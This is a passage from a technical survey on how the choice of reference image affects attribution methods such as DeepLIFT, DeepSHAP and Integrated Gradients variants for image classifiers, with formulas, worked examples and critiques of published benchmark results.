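Colour alone can't explain DeepSHAP's lead on ImageNet, because averaging made little difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are also in colour. The lead is therefore not clear evidence that a single reference works for digits on black but not for colour photographs. The image size, the number of classes and the network also differ between the two datasets, and any of these could be responsible. A better test would compare colour and greyscale versions of the same photographs, using networks of the same design.

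Gevaert and colleagues say that DeepSHAP averages over multiple reference images, but not which images or how many. They don't specify DeepLIFT's reference either. If they kept Captum's default of zeros, the reference was the average pixel value of each dataset, because they normalised the images. That average was also the main fill value in their masking tests, which could have favoured DeepLIFT. This would not explain DeepSHAP's lead on ImageNet, but it might have contributed to DeepLIFT's success on MNIST.

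The share of images also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The two methods had very similar scores overall, so DeepSHAP may have won on many ImageNet photographs by small amounts. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should test on their own data whether DeepSHAP is worth the extra computation. For small images like those in CIFAR-10, their results give little reason to use many references.

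### Whether the choice has only moved

Averaging replaces the choice of an image with the choice of a distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem. They argue that the training data is a better-justified choice than the alternatives. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so the user can adopt that distribution instead of inventing one.

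This is a good argument against noise, but the training data isn't neutral. If most training photographs have a blue sky at the top, a blue sky is close to the average reference and may get little credit. Adding night scenes to the reference set would change the scores without changing the network. The training data also doesn't suit every question. Someone who wants to know why the network chose apple over orange still needs references with oranges.

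Specialists in other fields choose the reference distribution to fit the question. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics that averages over background events, the ordinary collisions among which physicists search for a signal. This can give more meaningful scores than a reference of zero. Most users of ImageNet classifiers, however, have no comparable set of photographs without a subject.

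The objection is right that a choice remains, but this choice is usually less damaging because the references in a varied set rarely all match the input image at the same pixel. "A random sample of 100 training images" is also easy to report, though other researchers need the list of images to reproduce the map exactly.

### Weighted and selected sets

Expected Gradients counts every sampled reference equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, argue that some references suit a photograph better than others and should count for more. They use six references for each photograph:

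- black
- white
- the median value of each colour channel in the photograph
- the average colour of its four corners
- two images of uniform noise

For each reference, the method first computes an Integrated Gradients map. It then finds $D_k$, the number of highest-scoring pixels that must be masked for the network's output to fall to half its original value. A low $D_k$ suggests that the pixels the map scores highest matter to the output, so the reference gets a weight proportional to $1/D_k$. If $D_k$ is 1,000 for the black reference and 3,000 for the white one, the black reference gets three times the weight. In the edge detector, these weights would bring back the uneven split of 0.6 and 0.2.

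Tran and colleagues compared these weights with a plain average on seven networks, using photographs from ImageNet and COCO, which includes outlines of the objects. The deletion score measures the network's average output as the top-ranked pixels are progressively removed. The overlap score measures how many of the top-ranked pixels fall on the object.

| Average over seven networks | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
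|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| Overlap score (higher is better) | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| Time per image | 0.60 seconds | 3.45 seconds |

The deletion score improves partly because the method chooses its weights with a very similar masking test on the same photograph. The overlap score doesn't have this problem, but using it assumes that a good map covers the object, which is wrong if the network relies on the background. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap score measures agreement with the outlines, not what caused the prediction.

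Their plain average, which they call Expected Gradients, uses the same six images instead of training photographs. The results therefore show that weighting these six images works better than averaging them equally, but not that it beats using a sample of training data. Some of the six references seem to contribute little, because both scores stayed almost the same when the researchers dropped those with less than a quarter of the average weight. Dropping them saved hardly any time, since the method has to test every reference before it can discard one.

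Weighting also requires a fill value for the pixels removed in the masking test, so the choice of reference now depends on another colour that is supposed to mean "absent". The weights also differ between photographs, so the second term of the total, $F(x) - \sum_k w_k F(r^{(k)})$, changes from one photograph to the next. Totals for two photographs were directly comparable with a fixed distribution, but they no longer are.

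Shapley Integrated Gradients, which Martino and Tschiatschek also discuss, builds its set of references by proportional sampling to imitate the combinations of present and absent features that Shapley values average over. Martino and Tschiatschek define the reference by the network's output instead of choosing a set of images. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability.

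## Changing the method so that the reference matters less

Someone still has to pick the images in a weighted set of references. Other researchers change the attribution method so that this choice has less effect or appears to have none. Most of their proposals are versions of Integrated Gradients that change the path from the reference to the photograph.

Let $\gamma(t)$ be any path of images that starts at the reference $x^0$ when $t = 0$ and ends at the photograph $x$ when $t = 1$. The score of input $i$ is

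$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial \gamma_i(t)}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Ordinary Integrated Gradients is the special case of a straight line. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$ for every path, so the total depends on the reference as before. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i \int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t)\,dt = w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0)$$

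whichever path the user takes. A better path can therefore help only where the network is nonlinear, and no path can make the reference irrelevant for every network.

### Sharpening a blurred photograph

With a black reference, the straight path gradually brightens the photograph. Blur Integrated Gradients, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), starts from a heavily blurred copy and gradually sharpens it. If $L(\alpha)$ is the photograph after Gaussian blurring of strength $\alpha$, the score is

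$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial L_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Xu and colleagues chose blurring because it only destroys structure. If a path creates new features on the way, the map may give credit to things that aren't in the photograph. A reference of random noise has this problem, and in one of their examples it left spurious marks outside a starfish. Gaussian blurring never makes a bright spot brighter or adds a new one. They cite a theorem that the Gaussian is the only smoothing filter that has this property, treats horizontal and vertical directions alike, treats all scales alike and changes continuously with the strength of the blur.

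They also say that the method removes the need to choose a reference. For some units, this is nearly true. One example is the edge detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2 - 0.2)$ on the border between a wide white area and a wide black one. While the blur has a standard deviation of more than about 2 pixels, the two pixels differ by less than 0.2 and the unit is off. As the blur shrinks, the unit switches on when the pixels reach 0.6 and 0.4. They then move to 1 and 0, so each scores 0.4. Starting from a blur of 10 pixels or 50 gives the same scores, because the unit stays off until the blur falls to about 2 pixels.

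Units that respond to large areas of colour, by contrast, can already be active at the start of the path, because even a strong blur can leave much of the colour in place. Suppose the strongest blur has a standard deviation of 35 pixels, and the orange-red pixel $(1, 0.2, 0)$ lies in the middle of a square of its own colour, 100 pixels wide, on a black background. After blurring, the pixel keeps about 72% of its colour. The red-detecting unit from the earlier example therefore returns 0.79 at the start of the path, and the scores explain only the remaining 0.51 of its full output of 1.3. A stronger blur would increase the amount they explain.

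A fully blurred image, $L(\alpha_{\max})$, is still a reference, because the scores add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for that image. Xu and colleagues tell users to make $\alpha_{\max}$ large enough for the image to be "information-less", which is what Sundararajan, Taly and Yan asked of the black image. The user no longer picks the reference's colour, which instead depends on the photograph and the software. If the software mirrors the picture at its borders, unlimited blurring leads to the photograph's average colour. If it treats everything outside the picture as zeros, the image fades to zero, and the preprocessing determines which colour zero represents.

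Xu and colleagues say that Integrated Gradients has a bias towards colour that depends on the contrast with the reference, and that their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, is biased towards shape. For a photograph of a baboon, Integrated Gradients with a greyscale copy as the reference highlighted the pink face and bottom, while Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the outline of the head and limbs.

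The blurring path adds information about scale. For the class "steel arch bridge", most of the credit accumulated while the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 to 3, and for "Maltese dog" while it fell from 3 to 0, which suggests that the network needs finer detail to tell breeds apart. Xu and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate pixels inside human-drawn boxes around the object from those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, their method scored 0.738, against 0.710 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference and 0.729 for the average of black and white. On retinal photographs, it scored 0.831, against 0.828 with the black reference. These gains are modest, and adding a second reference to Integrated Gradients achieved much of the gain on ImageNet.

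### Moving the least sensitive pixels first

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues had a different complaint in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021). Their target was noise, the specks of credit that Integrated Gradients scatters over irrelevant parts of a photograph. They trace some of it to places on the straight path where the network's output is very steep in directions that have nothing to do with the path. Guided Integrated Gradients steers around them by moving only some of the pixels at a time:

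$$\gamma_i'(t) = \begin{cases} x_i - x_i^0 & \text{if } i \in S(t), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The set $S(t)$ contains the inputs with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. The software moves about a tenth of the inputs at each step and then recalculates the gradients. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel, unlike those in Integrated Gradients.

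A pixel that matches the reference keeps the same value along this path, so its score is still zero. With a black reference, the killer whale's black skin would get no more credit than it does under ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method on closed loops, which go from an image to two random points and back again. Each loop cancels against its own reverse, so the average score over all possible loops is zero for every pixel, and they treated any non-zero score as an error. Over 10,000 loops on each of three networks, the mean squared error of Guided Integrated Gradients was between 3.6 and 5.2 times smaller than that of ordinary Integrated Gradients. A low error would help anyone who changes references, because it would mean that going from black to the photograph gives nearly the same scores as going from black to white and then to the photograph. But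 the guided path tends to keep individual scores small, which lowers the squared error even if the scores are no more consistent.

Guided Integrated Gradients also adds a setting, the number of "anchor" points at which the path is forced back to the straight line. A path that strays too far from that line can pass through images unlike any the network has seen. On retinal photographs, the method scored 0.619 without anchors for agreement with the lesions that specialists had outlined, compared with 0.833 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. With 20 anchors it scored 0.863, but on ImageNet photographs it did better without any. These scores still change when the reference is white or random noise instead of black, so the method reduces noise in the attributions but doesn't resolve the choice of reference.

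### References that resemble the photograph

Instead of bending the path, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues shorten it in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). They start from a function with two linear regions:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both inputs are at most } 1, \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both inputs are above } 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the scores 2.5 and 3.5 at the point $(1.5, 1.5)$, and 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. Both points lie in the second region, where $x_1$ counts three times as much as $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets more credit at the first point. Yang and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. The scores aren't wrong, because two thirds of the path from zero to $(1.5, 1.5)$ lies in the first region. But a user who wants to know how the network treats inputs like this one would expect a ratio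 of 3 to 1.

Their remedy is to put the reference in the same region as the input. They argue that the attribution then depends only on the region's weights, a property called weak dependence. This holds only if every input feature differs from its reference value by the same amount. For the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the reference $(1.4, 1.2)$, which are in the same region, the scores are $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The scores lose the 3-to-1 ratio of the weights because they still include the factor $x_i - x_i^0$, which the paper's proof leaves out.

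For real networks, nobody can easily work out where the linear regions lie, so the method approximates them in several steps:

1. Run the network on all the training images and record the logits.
2. Sort the images into a few "neighbourhoods" with similar logits.
3. Find the neighbourhood to which the photograph belongs, and divide it into smaller clusters.
4. Use the image nearest the centre of each cluster as a reference, weighted by the size of the cluster.
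5. Average the scores over these references, as Expected Gradients does.

Yang and colleagues used nine neighbourhoods for the VGG16 network and seven for ResNet-34. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the nine neighbourhoods average about 140,000 images each. Straight lines between images in the same neighbourhood almost certainly cross many linear regions, so the theory does little to explain the method's results. The method is closer to Expected Gradients with a more selective reference set.

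That selectivity seems to help. The researchers compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 20 gradient calculations for each map. The insertion test restores the top-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the output recovers. On ResNet-34, Integrated Gradients scored 0.489, Expected Gradients 0.526 and Local Path Integration 0.547. In the deletion test, where lower is better, Expected Gradients (0.259) and Local Path Integration (0.257) were almost level.

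The choice of reference now depends on the clustering, which changes what the attribution scores mean. References for a ship image will mostly be images that the network scores similarly, perhaps of other boats and vehicles. Features they share with the ship image, such as water, may get little credit even if the network relies on them to recognise ships.

### Adding coarse structure before detail

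Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also build the photograph up from coarse to fine, but without blurring. For each colour channel, they treat the difference between photograph and reference as a matrix and split it with a singular value decomposition:

$$x - x^0 = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

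Each term is a simple pattern, one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The terms with large $\sigma_i$ usually hold the broad layout of a natural image, and those with small $\sigma_i$ hold texture and noise. The path fades them in one after another:

$$\gamma(t) = x^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{R} \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{t - s_i}{\omega},\, 0\right),\, 1\right) \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

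The setting $\omega$ controls how much the terms overlap. When $\omega$ is 1, all the terms fade in together and the path is the ordinary straight line. Kim and colleagues use 0.4. The largest term then fades in over the first 40% of the path, a term half as large fades in between 30% and 70%, and the smallest terms fade in over the last 40%.

Unlike the guided path, this one can give credit to a pixel that matches the reference. For example, a two-by-two block might have three white pixels and one black pixel, with a black reference. The difference matrix has ones for the white pixels and a zero for the black one, but its first term has the value 0.45 at the black pixel. If the terms are added strictly in order, that pixel brightens from 0 to 0.45 and then darkens again as the second term is added. These changes cancel in a linear model, so the pixel's score is zero, but in a deep network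 the gradient may change between them and leave some credit. This credit is hard to interpret because it comes from temporary patterns that belong to neither image. In the same example, the white pixel diagonally opposite the black one temporarily reaches 1.17, which is brighter than white.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet by subtracting each method's deletion score from its insertion score. Some of the results were:

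| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Integrated Gradients and its guided and spectral versions all used a zero reference, so the large differences between them come from the path alone. The spectral path takes only about 16% longer to compute than the straight one. The blur version changed both the path and the starting image, which was blurred with a maximum standard deviation of 35 pixels, so either change could explain its lead over Integrated Gradients. The spectral method didn't always do best, as Blur Integrated Gradients beat it with ResNet-18 on photographs of pets and of flowers.

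Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method "inherits the standard IG assumption of a fixed baseline", and they leave adaptive references to future work. They report that its test score varies much less across three references than that of Integrated Gradients. But two maps can score equally well and still highlight different pixels, so a stable score doesn't show that the maps are stable.

### A uniform prediction as the reference

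Martino and Tschiatschek go further with FRInGe (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients). The method searches for a path of images from the photograph to an image for which the model gives their reference prediction, a probability of $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes.

The first step is to plan a route between the two predictions. The square roots of a set of probabilities have squares that add up to 1, so they form a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc across it. If $p$ is the prediction for the photograph, $q$ is the uniform prediction and $\theta$ is the angle between $\sqrt{p}$ and $\sqrt{q}$, the arc is

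$$s(t) = \frac{\sin((1 - t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q},$$

and squaring each entry of $s(t)$ turns it back into probabilities. For a network with 1,000 classes that is certain of its answer, the halfway point gives the top class a probability of about 52% and divides the rest equally among the others.

FRInGe then changes the photograph in small steps $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta_k v_k$, so that its prediction follows this route. It finds the direction $v_k$ by solving

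$$\big(G_k + \lambda I + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, L^{\top} L\big)\, v_k = g_k + \gamma_{\text{prior}}\, L^{\top} L\, x_k.$$

On the right, $g_k$ is the gradient of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next point on the route. The matrix $G_k$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to each change of the image, and $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. $L$ measures roughness, so the two terms with $L^{\top}L$ penalise rough changes and rough images. Finally, the method multiplies the gradient of the class's logit by each step along the path, adds up the products, and reverses the sign.

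The path has to end at some image $x_T$, and the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x_T)$. FRInGe therefore still has a reference image, but the algorithm, rather than the user, finds it. Many different images could produce a uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the path depends on the smoothing terms, the stabilising term and the limits on step size, so these settings also affect which image the search reaches.

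Their ablation experiments show how much the settings matter. In an example without the smoothing terms or $G_k$, the prediction changed substantially while the image stayed visually close to the original. Like the altered microscope photograph, such an endpoint would still contain a lot of signal. Smoothing steers the search away from such images. It therefore determines what counts as an image without information, as the colour of the reference did before.

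The search may also end before the prediction becomes uniform. Without the limit on how far each step can move the image, ResNet-50's final predictions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) of 2.4 from uniform. A prediction spread equally over about 90 of the 1,000 classes would have the same divergence. The limit makes the sum of the scores more accurate but tends to leave the final prediction further from uniform.

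One test on six ImageNet networks measured how closely the sizes of the scores, not just their order, matched the change in the network's confidence as pixels were restored. FRInGe had the highest average of eleven methods on five of the networks. On ResNet-18 it reached 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.443 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients beat FRInGe in the plain insertion test, by 0.563 to 0.492, perhaps because the test replaced missing pixels with blur. FRInGe is slow, taking 44 to 319 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. A simplified version that only distinguishes the explained class from all the others was about 11 times faster in a trial on 64 images, but its scores missed the total they should add up to by 48% on average, compared with 5.5% for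 the full method.

### Comparing feature maps instead of pixels

The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces feature maps, coarse grids that record where the network found complex patterns such as eyes or wheels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, run the network on the photograph and on a reference and compare these grids instead of the pixels. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map for the photograph and $\bar{A}^k$ the one for the reference, the score at row $u$ and column $v$ is

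$$S_{uv} = \sum_k M_k\,\big(A^k_{uv} - \bar{A}^k_{uv}\big).$$

The weight $M_k$ is the multiplier from that map to the logit, averaged over all positions in the map. Zhang and colleagues calculate these multipliers with the same fraction as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. A-FMI is therefore close to DeepLIFT applied only to the layers after the last convolution.

This allows black objects to receive credit even with a black reference. A killer whale's skin can receive credit, for example, because the whale activates feature maps that a plain black image does not. Zhang and colleagues use one reference for every photograph and say that the choice has little effect on the scores, citing example maps for black, white and random references.

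For some networks, most of this stability comes from the architecture. In ResNet-50, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so the multipliers are fixed weights that don't depend on the reference. The reference can therefore affect only $\bar{A}^k$. A uniform image produces much the same activation everywhere, apart from border effects, so subtracting it shifts the whole map up or down but hardly changes which areas rank highest.

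The drawback of A-FMI is its low resolution. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 cells, so there is one score for every block of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 input values. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph makes the map smooth but adds no detail. The scores also don't separate the colour channels, so a user can't tell whether the network responded to the presence of red or to the lack of green and blue. The black and white references disagreed on this point in the earlier example, and A-FMI avoids the disagreement by not explaining the layers in which it arises.

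In an insertion test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, A-FMI scored 0.591 on the VGG19 network, while DeepLIFT scored 0.167 and Integrated Gradients 0.218. But Grad-CAM, an older method that weights the same feature maps by their gradients and uses no reference, scored 0.534. On ResNet-50 the gap was smaller, with A-FMI at 0.651 and Grad-CAM at 0.638. Most of the improvement over DeepLIFT therefore comes from working with feature maps, and only a little from how Zhang and colleagues use the reference.

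### Doing without a reference

The radical solution is to use a plain gradient map, which needs only the photograph because it doesn't follow a path from a reference. It gives the 3-to-1 ratio that Yang and colleagues wanted at both of their points, and it passed Kindermans and colleagues' test with shifted pixel values.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider the lack of a reference a limitation. They argue that plain gradients describe only how the output behaves at the specific input, "without considering how the output behaves over a range of inputs". In the saturated network, for example, the gradients are zero for both inputs. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, also gives zero there and can miss evidence against a class.

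By DeepLIFT's definitions, the Rescale multiplier approaches the ordinary gradient as the reference approaches the photograph. A gradient map therefore shows the limit of these multipliers, without the input differences that DeepLIFT multiplies them by, so its values don't add up to a meaningful total. A gradient can show that the logit would rise if a pixel became slightly redder, but not how much of a fire engine's logit of 14 came from its red paint.

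In practice, plain gradients lose less than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues included them in their ImageNet comparison:

| Test | Network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 | 0.418 | 0.425 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-34 | 0.487 | 0.489 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | VGG16 | 0.204 | 0.222 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-34 | 0.175 | 0.425 |

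The last figure for Integrated Gradients is odd, because removing pixels in random order scored 0.356 and a useful map should do better. Even without that row, the two methods are about equal. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients agreed slightly better with human-drawn boxes on ImageNet (0.655 against 0.634 with an Inception network). However, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network at all scored 0.610, so this measure is little help in judging either method.

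These tests use only the ranking of the pixels, and a gradient may be good enough for that. They don't show that gradients can replace a method that divides a total among the pixels. A user who only needs to find the sensitive areas of a photograph can reasonably choose a reference-free method, but explaining what produced the output requires specifying a reference to compare it with.

Plain gradients still depend on one aspect of how the image is encoded, the scale of each colour channel. If preprocessing halves the values of the blue channel and the network's weights compensate, the predictions stay the same but the gradients for blue double. The usual ImageNet normalisation gives the three channels nearly equal scales, so the effect is small.

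## Evidence that a poor reference makes explanations worse

DeepLIFT requires a reference image, whereas plain gradients do not. Changing the reference changes the map, which follows from the formulas and is easy to see in examples. It is much harder to show that some references make the map less faithful, with high scores going to pixels on which the network hardly relies. This is because two different maps can both be right. Mamalakis and colleagues' four maps of the year 2022 differed widely, yet each was a correct answer to a different question.

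To support the claim that a poor reference makes explanations less faithful, a study has to change the reference while keeping the network, images and attribution method the same. It also has to score the maps by something other than how sensible they look. Few studies do both, and the one that raised the issue for DeepLIFT on colour images did not vary the reference.

### How c-Eval scores an explanation

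Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, proposed a way to compare explanations from different methods. (They are not the group that studied tissue slides.) An explanation here is a set of highlighted pixels, such as the 10% with the highest scores. If those pixels really drive the prediction, it should be hard to change the prediction by altering only the others. The score is therefore the size of the smallest change outside the highlighted set $e$ that makes the network choose another class:

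$$c(e) = \min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ gets a different class and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \in e.$$

The score $c(e)$ is the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction while the pixels highlighted by explanation $e$ stay fixed. A higher score means a better explanation. Some photographs are easier to push into another class than others, so Vu and colleagues divide $c(e)$ by $c(\varnothing)$, the smallest such change when every pixel can change. They compare only explanations of similar size, because highlighting more pixels always makes the prediction harder to change.

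A small example shows how the choice of reference could affect this score. Suppose a linear classifier prefers class A to class B by a margin of $p_2 - 3p_1$, and the image has a dark pixel $p_1 = 0.1$ and a bright one $p_2 = 0.9$. The margin is 0.6. With both pixels free, the smallest change that removes it is $0.6/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.19$. If $p_1$ is fixed, $p_2$ has to fall by 0.6, and if $p_2$ is fixed, $p_1$ has to rise by only 0.2. Highlighting the dark pixel therefore gives a ratio of 3.16, and highlighting the bright one gives 1.05. DeepLIFT picks a different pixel depending on the reference:

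| Reference | Score of dark pixel | Score of bright pixel | Pixel highlighted | c-Eval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.3 | 0.9 | bright | 1.05 |
| Mid-grey | 1.2 | 0.4 | dark | 3.16 |
| White | 2.7 | −0.1 | dark | 3.16 |

A black reference can lower DeepLIFT's c-Eval score when darkness is the evidence for a class. But DeepLIFT's attributions are still correct as contributions to the change in output from the black reference. In a linear classifier with two classes, c-Eval depends only on the weights of the pixels left free, not on the pixels' values. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, which is closer to what a gradient measures than to what DeepLIFT measures.

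Finding the smallest change exactly is slow, so the large experiments use two faster searches that find a small change but not always the smallest. The scores of different explanations can also be close. For one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, Vu and colleagues compared a plain square in the middle of the picture with an explanation from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image. With the slow, accurate search, LIME scored 0.630 and the square 0.615.

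### DeepLIFT on digits and on colour photographs

Vu and colleagues ran c-Eval on three datasets. Caltech101 is a collection of photographs of objects.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 1,000 | 500 | 700 |
| Colour | no | yes | yes |
| Classifier | two digit classifiers from earlier papers | a version of VGG for small images | VGG19 |
| What the explanation highlights | single pixels, 10% of the image | segments of neighbouring pixels | segments, about 20% of the image |
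| Methods compared | eight | four | four |

On MNIST, they took DeepLIFT's settings from its developers' code. On the colour datasets, they compared DeepLIFT with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and DeepLIFT did relatively worse than it had on digits. They write that they had not calibrated its reference, because no calibration procedure for colour images was available, and that this "might be the reason" for the decline.

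The wording is suitably cautious, because the experiment can't separate the effect of the reference from everything else that changed. The difference between the classifiers could also explain the result. VGG19 is much deeper than the digit classifier from the DeepLIFT paper. It also has five max-pooling layers, which the digit classifier lacks and DeepLIFT's rules handle less well.

The features also changed on the colour images, where Vu and colleagues summed the pixel scores in each segment and kept the segments with the highest totals. Positive and negative scores within a segment cancel, so a method can rank single pixels well but segments badly.

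DeepLIFT's rank also depends on how well the other methods perform. Vu and colleagues expected LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to beat it on Caltech101 because they consider those methods designed for medium-sized and large images. Grad-CAM was at a particular disadvantage on CIFAR-10, where the last convolutional layer divides the image into only four regions. Grad-CAM's scores improved on Caltech101, so DeepLIFT could have fallen behind it without getting worse.

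The decline doesn't clearly match the change from greyscale to colour either. Vu and colleagues say in one passage that DeepLIFT gets worse from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to Caltech101, and in another that it gets worse on both colour datasets. If most of the drop came between CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, colour can't explain it, because both datasets are in colour.

Vu and colleagues never tried a calibrated reference, and they don't say which reference they used for the colour images. Their remark is therefore a reasonable conjecture about a result with several possible causes.

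Vu and colleagues' MNIST results give two further reasons for caution. c-Eval and the digit-erasing test from the DeepLIFT paper mostly ranked the methods in the same order, but they disagreed about DeepLIFT for images of 4 and 8. Vu and colleagues also noticed that only SHAP highlighted the empty gap at the top of a 4, where added ink would turn it into another digit. DeepLIFT with a black reference has to give that gap a score of zero, just like the empty middle of a 0.

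### Black, white and random references compared by eye

Zhang and colleagues varied the reference alone. They explained VGG19's predictions for ImageNet photographs using DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, Integrated Gradients and their own method, A-FMI, which scores feature maps instead of pixels. They ran each method with a black, a white and a random reference.

The maps from DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients shifted as the formulas predict. Both methods concentrated on the black background behind a white dog when the reference was white, and on the white background behind green apples when the reference was black. Zhang and colleagues found the maps from the random reference unsatisfactory as well. A-FMI's maps stayed much more consistent.

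This is good evidence that the reference affects which pixels get credit, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence that the maps became less faithful. Zhang and colleagues assume that a good map covers the dog, but they did not check how much VGG19 relies on the background. The black background also accounts for most of the difference between the photograph and a white image.

They also ran an insertion test, though only with the black reference, and recorded how often the network got the class right. The results included the following:

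| Ranking of the pixels | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Plain gradient | 0.166 | 0.224 |
| DeepLIFT, black reference | 0.167 | 0.181 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.218 | 0.286 |

DeepLIFT did no better than a gradient map, which needs no reference. This result is equally consistent with black being a poor reference for photographs and with DeepLIFT doing poorly on these networks whatever the reference. Running the same test with the white and random references would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

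Other comparisons also show that the reference changes the map, but not that the map gets worse. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024), Integrated Gradients with a black reference missed the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot when the photographs' brightness or saturation was altered. With noise as the reference, neighbouring pixels of the same object got very uneven scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that DeepLIFT's feature scores "varied greatly" with the reference on synthetic non-image data, so the sensitivity isn't specific to colour.

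The reference seems to matter less when the method scores feature maps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which explains classifiers through concepts such as the stripes of a zebra, applied Integrated Gradients to the feature maps of three networks. It compared references of zero, the dataset mean and random noise, using 200 images for each of five class-concept pairs. The mean and noise references gave scores close to those from the zero reference, especially the mean. One likely reason is that a zero in a feature map usually means the network did not find the pattern, much as black in an image of a digit means there is no ink. The result is reassuring for methods like A-FMI, but it is weak evidence about pixel scores.

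### DeepLIFT and black objects in CIFAR-10

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) report a small experiment that is the closest thing to a controlled test of DeepLIFT on colour images. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 76% test accuracy and explained its predictions for three pictures of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. They compared DeepLIFT using a single black reference with DeepLIFT averaged over 1,000 random training images as references.

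Besides inspecting the maps, researchers sorted the pixels into ten groups by brightness and added up the absolute scores in each group. With the black reference, the darkest pixels received very little credit even though there were many of them. With the training images as the reference, they received a large share. Integrated Gradients and a sampling method called IME showed the same pattern.

This experiment measures how little credit goes to pixels of the reference's colour, but not whether the network relied on those pixels. A pixel that is exactly black must score zero against a black reference, so part of the result was certain in advance. Chen and colleagues judged the black pixels to be important by looking at the pictures. If the network recognised the ostrich mainly by the pale ground around it, the map from the black reference could be the more faithful one. The experiment also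 changed the number of references as well as their colour, so it can't show whether a single grey or blurred image would have done as well.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness, but on medical records. A network predicted from survey data whether people would die within 15 years, and DeepSHAP explained its predictions for 1,137 older men. They compared two sets of references, a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole survey and the group of older men. They then hid the features in order of their scores and recorded how the predictions changed. Using the older men as references did substantially better.

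Here the scores became more useful with a better-matched reference, even though the network, the people and the method stayed the same. However, the test hid features by replacing them with the average for older men. The test and the better-matched reference therefore represented missing features in the same way, which may account for some of the advantage.

### Removal tests on 1,000 photographs

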